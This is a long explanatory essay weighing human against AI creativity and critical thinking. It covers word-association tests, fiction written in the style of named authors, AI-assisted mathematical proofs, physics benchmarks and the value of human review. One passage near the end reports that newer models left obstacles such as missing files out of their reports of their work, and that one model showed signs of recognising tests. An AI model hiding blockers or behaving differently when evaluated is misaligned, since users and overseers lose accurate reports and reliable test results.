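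The newer word-list data show the same pattern. The top half of people in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' sample had a higher average than any model tested. In Shen and Uzzi's study, people's scores ran from about 35 to 95 and AI scores only from about 70 to 85. Even the best of some 200,000 AI lists scored well below the best human ones, so the human lead at the top doesn't come just from comparing the luckiest person with a model's average. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), which used a different word-association test, reports a much smaller gap at the top, 0.850 for people and 0.825 for models. The gap at the bottom was far larger, at 0.346 for the lowest-scoring person and 0.689 for the lowest-scoring model.

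AGC-Bench provides weaker evidence than its summary suggests that the best people outperform the best models. Beaty and colleagues compared 201 people with 80 models on five tasks: alternate uses, scientific ideas, design problems, metaphors and short stories. On a scale where zero is about average for everyone who took part, the top person scored +0.65 and the top model, Moonshot's Kimi K2, scored +0.53. But the best of 201 entrants will tend to beat the best of 80 even if the two groups are equally good. People made up about 72% of the entrants, and Beaty and colleagues report that they took about the same share of the top 30 places. People were therefore no more likely than models to reach the top 30 on these tasks.

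If the best people do have an edge over AI, it is of limited use to everyone else. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, its average score beat 72% of people. If only about a quarter of people have an advantage, it is reasonable to tell a gifted person to rely on their ideas, but that is poor general career advice. Laypeople compare even less well with AI on some tests. In the pooled studies, AI led them by 0.92 standard deviations, which means a typical AI answer beat about 82% of them if scores follow a bell curve.

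Weaker performers also gain most from using AI. Holzner and colleagues found that people with AI help were more creative than people without it by 0.27 on average. The gain was 0.65 for laypeople, while people from universities and businesses showed no clear gain. This helps people who struggle to think of ideas, but erodes the advantage of colleagues who are moderately good at it. If the same thing happens at work, almost anyone could come up with decent ideas, just as almost anyone can now do much of the work of the inventory clerks that Autor and Thompson studied.

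### Why a varied pool matters

Most comparisons measure whether people or AI have better ideas on average, but the average matters little to an organisation that can collect many ideas and keep one.

Suppose a company wants a name for a product and can score any suggestion from 0 to 100. Each of a chatbot's suggestions scores 75, 79 or 83, with equal chances. Each suggestion from a person scores 59, 79 or 99, again with equal chances. Both average 79, so a company that takes the first suggestion it gets has no reason to prefer either. If it collects several independent suggestions and keeps the best one, it can expect these scores:

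| Suggestions collected | Best from the chatbot | Best from people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 81.7 | 92.3 |
| 10 | 82.9 | 98.7 |

With ten suggestions from people, there is a 98% chance that at least one scores 99. People would still beat AI if all their suggestions were nine points worse, because the best of ten would then average about 90. This assumes the company can recognise the best suggestion; otherwise, only the average score matters.

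The suggestions must also differ from one another. If ten employees ask the same chatbot and it gives them all the same name, the company has only one suggestion to choose from and is back to 79. AI's answers do repeat more than people's. The word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the lists that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues collected from GPT-4 Turbo, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4%. When Shen and his colleagues drew 1,000 words at random from each group's answers, they found 577 different words from people and 181 from AI.

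AI can make up for some of this by volume, because extra answers cost almost nothing. In the experiment with 467 people, ten answers from one model were collectively as creative as eight to ten people. Beyond that, matching each extra person took two more answers. So an organisation that asks a model many times will get more variety than one that asks once, but less than it would get from the same number of people.

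Most people use AI to help with their own ideas, which can improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. In the best-known experiment, the economists Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write short stories, some alone and some with the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative and better written, and the writers who had scored low on the Divergent Association Task gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to each other.

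Holzner and colleagues put the loss of variety when people use AI at 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect, but they had only six comparisons from four papers. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) finds a much smaller loss of 0.334, based on 61 effects from 19 studies. The smaller figure is probably the better guide because it rests on about ten times as many effects. A loss of that size would still matter if millions of people used a few similar systems, because similar ideas could accumulate across a whole industry in ways that experiments on small groups can't capture.

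Different companies' chatbots seem to be growing more alike, which may reduce the benefit of using several of them to come up with ideas. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the Alternate Uses Task and 100 open-ended requests from real users to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used embeddings to measure the distance in meaning between each answer and the answers that other companies' models of about the same age gave to the same question, with zero indicating the same meaning. The average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest for the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the real requests. The distance also fell in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, which used different models to represent each company.

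The study treated each model's whole list of uses as one answer, so the fall in variety could partly reflect lists that look more alike in wording and layout. It also collected only one answer per model for each question, so we learn little about how much variety a user could get by asking again. Still, the fall is a reason to doubt that competition between AI companies will keep ideas varied.

People may therefore be able to complement AI without having better ideas than it does. A person whose ideas are different from a chatbot's, even if no better, adds more to a pool of AI ideas than another chatbot would. This advantage depends on people doing some thinking before they consult the AI and on employers wanting more than one idea.

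### How far to trust the scores

A human lead of a few points on the Divergent Association Task may not mean much, because a computer can win by picking words at random. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) scored random nouns from a dictionary database in the same way as models' answers, and no family of models beat them. The test rewards novelty and ignores whether the words are appropriate. Turning up a model's temperature may therefore raise its score partly by adding noise.

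However, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that every model scored higher when asked for words that differ from each other than when asked for any ten words, so the models' answers are not just noise. Nakajima and colleagues also tried a version of the test in which the words must relate to a cue, such as "unity". Smaller models often did best, while more advanced ones gave answers that were more relevant but less novel. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful contributes to this.

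AGC-Bench shows how much the result depends on the scoring method. The narrow human lead came from embeddings, which measured how novel and varied each answer was. When Beaty and colleagues had their own AI judge grade the same answers, the models averaged 33.5 out of 50 against 22.1 for people. They had trained this judge only on AI answers graded by other AI models, so they warned it about bias towards AI and told it who had written each answer, which narrowed the gap to 31.5 against 24.1. Bias may not explain all of the remaining gap. When they had 50 of the answers reworded to make people's sound polished and the models' sound casual, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the judge was responding to the ideas more than to the style.

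The embedding scores also gave some odd results. The top-scoring person suggested using a brick as a paperweight, a door stop and a prop for two jokes about outdated phones. Kimi K2 suggested, among other things, a gavel for silencing everyone in a Zoom meeting. Many readers would prefer Kimi K2's answer. Under embedding scoring, Ministral 8B, a small model, rose from 69th among the 80 models on the wider benchmark to 3rd, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last.

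Human ratings are the obvious standard for judging ideas, and automated scores follow them only loosely. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, collected 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water, and had three trained people and six AI models rate them. The correlation between the average AI rating and the average human rating was 0.50, so the AI ratings accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the human ones. Several of the AI models were small and cheap, and stronger ones might match the human ratings more closely.

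*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found even weaker agreement between automated scores and human ratings on 200 short stories, half of them by AI. Most of the formulas it tested had correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 with human ratings, and it concluded that no automated method was a reliable substitute for human raters. Its AI judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, while human ratings of the two sets did not differ significantly. This is only indirect evidence about the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for a list of ideas rather than a story. But these results make the comparisons that used human raters the most trustworthy, and most of those tested older models.

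Even if the tests were scored perfectly, they might not predict creative achievement outside the laboratory. Zhuo and colleagues cite evidence that they do for people, but Tutone and colleagues call the link unproven for both people and AI. Even if Zhuo and colleagues are right, we can't assume the link holds for a chatbot, which may have seen many published answers to the question about the brick.

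Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect a general ability in models. In the AGC-Bench data, a model that did well in one area, such as humour, tended to do well in the others, and a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the differences between models. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge, though, that creativity that changes the framework in which people think is harder to test than creativity that recombines existing ideas. Frey and Osborne still reserved the framework-changing kind for people in 2023, and tests that ask for lists of words or uses for a brick measure almost none of it.

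## Can AI do the creative work of professional writers, artists and scientists?

Psychologists' creativity tests measure only ideas, such as uses for a brick, but professionals have to turn an idea into finished work that other professionals respect. Researchers have compared AI with professionals on some kinds of finished work, most carefully on literary prose.

### Imitating fifty famous authors

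In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which train many of the country's novelists, to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each excerpt, a writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage, then wrote up to 450 words covering the same content as that passage. Writers earned $75 an excerpt and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

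Readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers also served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited online.

In the second half of the study, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training on a narrow set of examples. They made 30 versions, each trained on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the new version to turn the descriptions back into the passages. They excluded the passages on which the writing task was based.

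Fine-tuning changed how often readers chose the AI's excerpt:

| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| MFA-trained | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

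The last column gives the study's own estimates. The third column is calculated from its odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. For example, the ratio for MFA-trained readers judging the quality of prompted AI writing is 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as roughly an eightfold preference for the human text. But this ratio divides the odds of picking the AI excerpt by the odds of picking the human one. In a choice between two excerpts, these odds are inverses, so the ratio is the square of the odds of picking the AI excerpt. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, so readers picked the AI excerpt about 27% of the time.

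When the AI was only prompted, its writing had habits that trained readers disliked. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, Dhillon mentioned over-explained emotions and stock metaphors. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs of AI writing. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

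General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on prompted excerpts and 0.12 on fine-tuned ones, while MFA-trained readers scored 0.41 and 0.67. General readers therefore leaned toward AI as a group, but their individual tastes varied widely. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, a small majority also preferred the AI passages, at 54% of more than 86,000 readers.

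The second half of the study also rests on few AI texts. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which readers compared with three human ones, so the thousands of judgements cover only 30 pieces of AI writing. Still, readers preferred the AI excerpt in more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, which would be very unlikely if the AI wrote no better than the human writers.

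We can learn only a limited amount about a novelist's work from 450-word imitations. The brief supplied the events, characters and style, so nobody had to decide what was worth writing about. The human writers also had to suppress whatever is distinctive in their own prose, and they received only 20 passages by an author, while a fine-tuned model had seen the author's entire output. The experiment was a poor test of whether AI could become the kind of author that other people imitate, but a fair test of pastiche, which is a real part of the market (ghostwriting, sequels, much genre fiction). Frey and Osborne had already conceded in 2023 that AI could imitate a style.

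Dhillon expects style to carry over to whole books, but he says that sustaining a plot and its characters over tens of thousands of words is harder, and that for now a person would have to steer the model scene by scene. His team used models from 2024, so newer ones may already do better. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for an MFA-trained writer, but the $81 doesn't cover editing the raw text into a book.

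The models had trouble imitating some writers. Dhillon names Tony Tulathimutte, whose fiction relies on transgressive humour and sudden changes of tone, and suggests that he has written too few books to train on. His style is the more likely obstacle, because the amount of training text had almost no relation to how well the models did across the authors in the study. A writer with a voice like his has some protection, but he was an exception among the 30.

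### Pictures and music

Blind tests of pictures and music mostly measure whether people can tell AI work from human work. In 2024 the writer Scott Alexander asked about 11,000 people to say which of 50 pictures were by AI. The median score was 60%, against 50% for guessing, and the two pictures they liked best were by AI. He had chosen AI pictures without the usual flaws, so the result applies to AI output selected by a person with a good eye. In 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed to identify which ones were AI-generated.

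These results make it hard to argue that audiences can hear or see whether a person made a work. They are weaker evidence about the jobs of designers and composers. Those jobs also involve working out what a client wants and revising until the client is happy, which a single finished picture doesn't test.

### Proofs of famous problems

Mathematics offers firmer evidence because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a persuasive style is no help.

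On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays close to a known estimate. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and that the organisations behind Lean confirmed it by the next day. Six weeks earlier, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem.

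Announcements like these don't show how often AI fails. Terence Tao, one of the most respected mathematicians alive, made this complaint in August in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He pointed to a better source, First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never published. In its second round, four AI systems attempted ten problems and expert referees marked the answers. Seven problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Those systems were public by the end of May, so they predate the autumn's results.

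*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account of what he and Claude each contributed to the proof. Alpöge had them combining two ideas that worked together in a simplified problem, and he found the setting in the full problem where the same trick might work. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

His example of Claude's contribution comes from a proof that builds on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about number systems built from polynomials. A polynomial can have a repeated zero, as (x − 1)² does at 1, and Stepanov's argument depends on such repetition. Finding repeated zeros takes something like differentiation, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates some of the missing repetition. The chain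 has about √X lifts when the primes in question run up to X. Alpöge expected that line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that AI could not have produced the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He is right that Alpöge's choices shaped the result, but nobody has reported running the same model without Alpöge or with a less gifted partner. Without that comparison, we can't say how much his guidance added or count the proof as human–AI synergy.

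A result from August suggests that the person guiding an AI needn't be a number theorist. A paper about the zeros of the function behind the Riemann hypothesis names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument. Jarred Sumner, a software developer, posed the problem and guided the investigation. According to Anthropic, Claude then searched for counterexamples, checked 54 papers to see whether the result was new, and proved it again from scratch. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the work and set it in context. In Scientific American, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and the result seemed to supply one.

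People have contributed most visibly after the proof exists. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists had built theory on the assumption that no method could lower the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted this assumption with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The saving is under 2% for a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, but any constant reduction in the exponent is enough to refute the assumption. Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the paper's main results in Lean. Vassilevska Williams wrote in an October 2026 note on the paper that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened the proof.

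Soon afterwards, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for the same problem. It avoids the advanced techniques used in Claude's version, and the whole solution is about five pages long.

Tao would call this digestion. He describes a series of stages: generating a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and giving it its proper place in the standard theory. He thinks AI can help least with the last stage, which he considers the most valuable. The Riemann proof has barely started this process. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

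Tao's reason, however, is that this stage requires broad agreement among mathematicians, which doesn't show that people write better explanations or find neater proofs. His essay assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI will soon be able to do a good share of research-level mathematics, and he notes that its explanations would then improve considerably too. An AI could well produce the next five-page version.

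AI has made less progress where nobody has a promising idea to start from. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent families of solutions it has among the fractions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that searchers, mostly with AI's help, have raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August 2026. They examined roughly 10 billion billion curves and found three of rank 32 or more. All the new curves came from a technique, pioneered by the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies in 2006, of slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, has since found several other surfaces that work as well. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Two of the searchers said that an answer seems to need a new idea, and that they saw no sign of one from people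 or computers.

### Calculations in physics

In physics, solving a problem is easier to separate from the rest of a scientist's work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each with an answer that a program could check but nobody could guess. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without hints but with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. It first seemed to have missed several more, but the specialists checked and found mistakes in their own solutions. Without web access it still solved 46, which suggests it has memorised much of the literature.

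Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research. Many contributors wrote theirs by changing a calculation from one of their recent papers. In one case they moved a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original researchers about a day. A solver has to find the earlier work, understand it and adapt it accurately, but doesn't need to invent a theory.

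No system solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Solving it required interpreting the question's terms a little loosely. One failure is weak evidence about AI's limits, but this problem resembles real research more than the others do, because researchers often have to work back from imprecise data to a cause.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

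These cases can test the claim that Frey and Osborne fell back on in 2023, that AI can recombine ideas but cannot make a conceptual leap. Their distinction resembles one by Margaret Boden, whose definition of creativity they had used ten years earlier. Boden described three ways of having new ideas. People can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image. They can explore an established style or theory to see what it permits, like a painter who adds another good picture to the Impressionist tradition. Or they can transform the style or theory by changing one of its rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, and composers did it when they gave up the home key.

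AI now combines familiar material and explores existing styles and theories at a professional level. The fine-tuned models explored the styles of living authors, and GPT-6 Astra explored the implications of known physics. Claude's 3SUM algorithm combines or extends familiar material because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it modifies techniques from 1981 and 1982.

It is harder to say whether AI has transformed anything. The 3SUM result overturned a belief that a whole field relied on, but with existing tools. Maynard's "new real idea" seems closer to a transformation, as does a chain of theta lifts that does something nobody knew how to do with whole numbers. But Alpöge presents the Riemann proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument, and mathematicians can't settle the question until they understand the proof.

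Some cases are also hard to place in Boden's categories. AlphaGo's famous move on the fifth line was within the rules of Go, which makes it exploration. But if we count the experts' conviction that such moves were bad as one of the rules, it was a transformation.

However, the rank problem still lacks a new idea, and Chandra and colleagues report that autonomous AI has not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics. The claim that AI can't transform a field is therefore unproven, and it looks weaker than it did in 2023. Even if it were true, it would be little comfort to most professionals, because few novelists, designers or physicists ever change the rules of their field. Most earn their living by combining and exploring.

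### Choosing the problem

Boden argued in 1998 that generating new ideas would be easier for AI than evaluating them. Proof checkers now do much of the evaluation in mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", but no such test exists for whether a problem is worth solving.

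Chandra and colleagues think that people are still better at coming up with interesting problems. When they asked AI systems for new problems, the systems focused on details that a physicist would find uninteresting. When a problem proved too hard, the systems were also poor at finding an easier one that was just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues call this a lack of "taste" and say it is an impression they can't quantify.

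The mathematical results seem to support them, since people posed all the famous problems that AI has solved. But this is weak evidence about AI's ability to pose problems. A company that wants to show what its model can do will naturally choose a well-known problem, because solving it will impress more people. Sumner, who is not a specialist, chose the problem in the August work, so choosing it took less expertise than one might expect.

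One good experiment tested an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had researchers in language technology propose project ideas, and other specialists rated these alongside the model's ideas without knowing which were which. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers judged the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more between proposal and finished project than scores for the human ones. The AI was better at proposing projects that looked original than ones that worked, which ratings of the proposals alone would not have shown.

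This is better support for human taste than the usual argument that taste is too subtle to teach a machine. Experts said the same about humour and conversation. Scientific journals record a great many problems that scientists thought worth solving, and a model could learn from that record much as the fine-tuned models learned from novelists' books. But it may learn what was interesting in the past better than what will be interesting next.

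When physicists call a problem interesting, they also partly mean that physicists care about it. One of the goals Tao lists for mathematics is that the next generation should guide the subject's future direction. If mathematicians keep that goal, people will go on choosing problems even if AI could choose them well, for the same reason that people still play chess.

But young researchers may find it harder to learn how to choose problems. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for a student, but that it no longer makes sense to assign them for the sake of the answer. Working through such problems also taught students which ones were worth pursuing, and students may now be less willing to spend weeks on a calculation that AI can do for $3.

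## Is critical thinking still something people do better?

Bussewitz's interviewees defend critical thinking partly because they believe people reason better than AI, and partly because somebody has to check AI's output. Human checking could remain useful even if AI reasons better than people on average, so the two claims need separate evidence.

Many people who work with AI expect critical thinking to remain a valuable human skill. Rani, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Skills in the Age of AI*, asked 17 computing students and four instructors to rate 11 mental skills for the present and for a future with more AI. The students' average rating for problem solving fell from 9.3 out of 10 to 6.5, but their rating for critical thinking fell only from 9.1 to 8.4. All four instructors gave critical thinking a 10 for both periods. These ratings show what 21 people at one university expect,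 and are only weak evidence that those people are right.

Rani and colleagues defined critical thinking as the ability to "evaluate information objectively and make reasoned judgments", which is too broad for a single test. People and AI are easier to compare on four parts of it: analysing an argument, weighing evidence, spotting errors, and knowing when to doubt.

### Analysing arguments and weighing evidence

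American law schools have long selected students with the Law School Admission Test, which asks what a short argument assumes, where it goes wrong or what would strengthen it. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 163, better than about 88% of test takers. Most test takers are graduates or about to be, so the average graduate has had no advantage over AI on this sort of question for more than three years. But the test's arguments are a paragraph long and its questions have one right answer, while a real argument may be spread over a long report that leaves many of its assumptions unstated.

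Medicine is a good field for testing how well evidence is weighed because doctors eventually learn what was wrong with the patient. Researchers in Boston gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of several dozen emergency patients from when they arrived. The model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in about two thirds of cases, and two senior doctors did so in about half.

A 2025 study by Liam McCoy and colleagues tested a narrower skill, changing your mind by the right amount. The test-taker reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then learns one more fact and says whether it makes the diagnosis more likely, less likely or neither. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, did about as well as medical students but worse than senior trainees and specialists. The models tended to change their estimates too much and seldom answered that the new fact made no difference. The scoring somewhat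 favours experienced doctors, because answers earn credit for agreeing with a panel of them. Still, overreacting to weak evidence is a fault, and it didn't show up in the Boston test, which only asked for a diagnosis. Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

### Spotting errors in expert work

In 2024 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise computer code caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same code, but also reported more bugs that weren't there. Research papers are a harder test. In SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of published papers with mistakes serious enough for a correction or retraction, the best model found only 21% of the mistakes, and only 6% of the mistakes it reported matched a known one. Later that year a team including James Zou of Stanford used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published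 AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable. SPOT counted any complaint that wasn't on its list of known mistakes as false, even if the complaint was correct, while Zou's team checked each complaint but couldn't tell how many mistakes the checker had missed. Still, the results show that AI can now find many real errors that authors and peer reviewers let through.

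Chandra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed errors in the specialists' own physics solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale when experts re-graded the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that specialists wrote to be very hard for AI. Of 98 apparent errors, 86 came from the benchmark, 4 from the grader and 8 from the model. Re-grading raised one model's average score from 47% to 73%.

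In both physics studies, the models gave answers that differed from the answer key without being asked to check it, and people then worked out which was right. The results are strong evidence that models make fewer mistakes than specialists on this kind of question, but weaker evidence that a model would notice a mistake in someone else's solution. The code and paper studies directly test whether models notice such mistakes.

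### Knowing when to doubt

The best case for a human edge in critical thinking is in knowing when to doubt. Strong models now make few mistakes in physics, but those they make often come from not questioning a familiar result. In one question from Humanity's Last Exam, a projectile explodes in flight and the solver has to work out where the pieces land. The textbook rule that the pieces' centre of mass stays on the original path holds only until a piece hits the ground, so it can be used to find the landing positions only if the pieces land together. GPT-5.6 Sol applied a centre-of-mass argument to the landing positions in all four attempts. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) found the same habit in a different set of questions, where stronger models sometimes gave a well-known textbook result instead of the one the question called for, or calculated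 a different quantity from the one requested.

Models can also doubt too much. Working without web access, GPT-6 Astra declared two of Chandra and colleagues' problems impossible when both had solutions.

In a 2025 study by Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, people and four chatbots predicted how well they would do on several tasks, then estimated afterwards how well they had done. Both were overconfident beforehand. People generally lowered their estimates after a poor result, but some chatbots didn't. Google's Gemini recognised on average fewer than one of 20 hand-drawn sketches, then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. This gives people an advantage, because they usually notice when they have just failed. However, the chatbots tested were about two years older than today's.

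Developers can make models bluff less. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that models bluff because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is the best strategy. They compared two models on difficult factual questions. The one that almost never declined to answer got 75% wrong, while the one that declined about half the time got 26% wrong and gave almost the same number of right answers. If developers can train models to decline in this way, people's advantage in knowing when to doubt may not last much longer than their advantage in analysing arguments.

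### How often AI is wrong in ordinary use

Results on hard physics problems are weak evidence of how well chatbots answer everyday questions. The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several tests of such answers. The largest, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), covered more than 150,000 answers from seven chatbots and AI search tools. Gardner's non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, asked questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

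The reported error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error:

| Test | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, all election questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Gardner, all election questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| Gardner, how and when to vote (October) | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Gardner, how and when to vote (October) | Could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step | 5.9% |

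Other reviews reported higher figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a September study that found nearly a third of answers about voting incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on 3,000 voter guides written by AI, in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time. A single error rate for AI would therefore mean very little. Results also vary by chatbot. On voting questions, Gardner's team found Claude wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. According to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit says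 it got comparable results on the web.

Voting rules are also an unusually difficult subject for a chatbot because they differ from state to state and change shortly before an election, so older web pages are often wrong. The tests show that anyone who relies on these answers needs to check them, but none put the same questions to people, so we can't tell whether a friend or neighbour would have done better.

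Some failures are hard to see in the answer itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, acknowledges that in two tests the company's new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception". Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduce these omissions. If someone asks for a summary of five sales reports and the AI can open only four, a summary of those four may still read well. A reviewer who looks for false sentences won't find any, and will catch the problem only by knowing what the fifth report should have added.

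Tests may also underestimate how often this happens at work. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and expects test results to become more misleading over time.

### When checking helps

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers and 5 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong answers and rejects 4% of the correct ones. On average, she catches 3 errors, misses 2, and rejects 3.8 of the 95 correct answers, so more than half of the answers she rejects are correct. She approves 93.2 answers, of which 2 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% of all answers to 2.1% of approved ones.

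Someone still has to redo the 6.8 answers she rejected. If she does this herself and gets 80% right, she adds about 1.4 new errors to the 2 she missed. The total falls from 5 to 3.4, so her checking helped. If she got fewer than about 56% right, checking would add more errors than it removed.

The same reviewer is less useful when the AI improves. If only 1 answer in 100 is wrong, she makes the final result worse:

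| | 5 answers in 100 wrong | 1 answer in 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she catches | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Good answers she rejects | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Share of her rejections that are mistaken | 56% | 87% |
| Wrong answers left after she redoes her rejections, 80% correctly | 3.4 | 1.3 |

To improve on the better AI, she would have to get more than about 87% of her redone answers right. Her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the same in both columns, but she now has far fewer errors to find and slightly more good answers to spoil. This may partly explain why, in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone.

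The example is optimistic in assuming that the reviewer still catches 60% of errors when errors are rarer. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

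The remaining errors are also harder to recognise. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 made few mistakes, and they were subtle. In one case, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the question. A reviewer who trusted the experts' solutions would have rejected several correct answers from GPT-6 Astra. When a reviewer's knowledge is less reliable than the model's, she can no longer use it to decide which answer is right.

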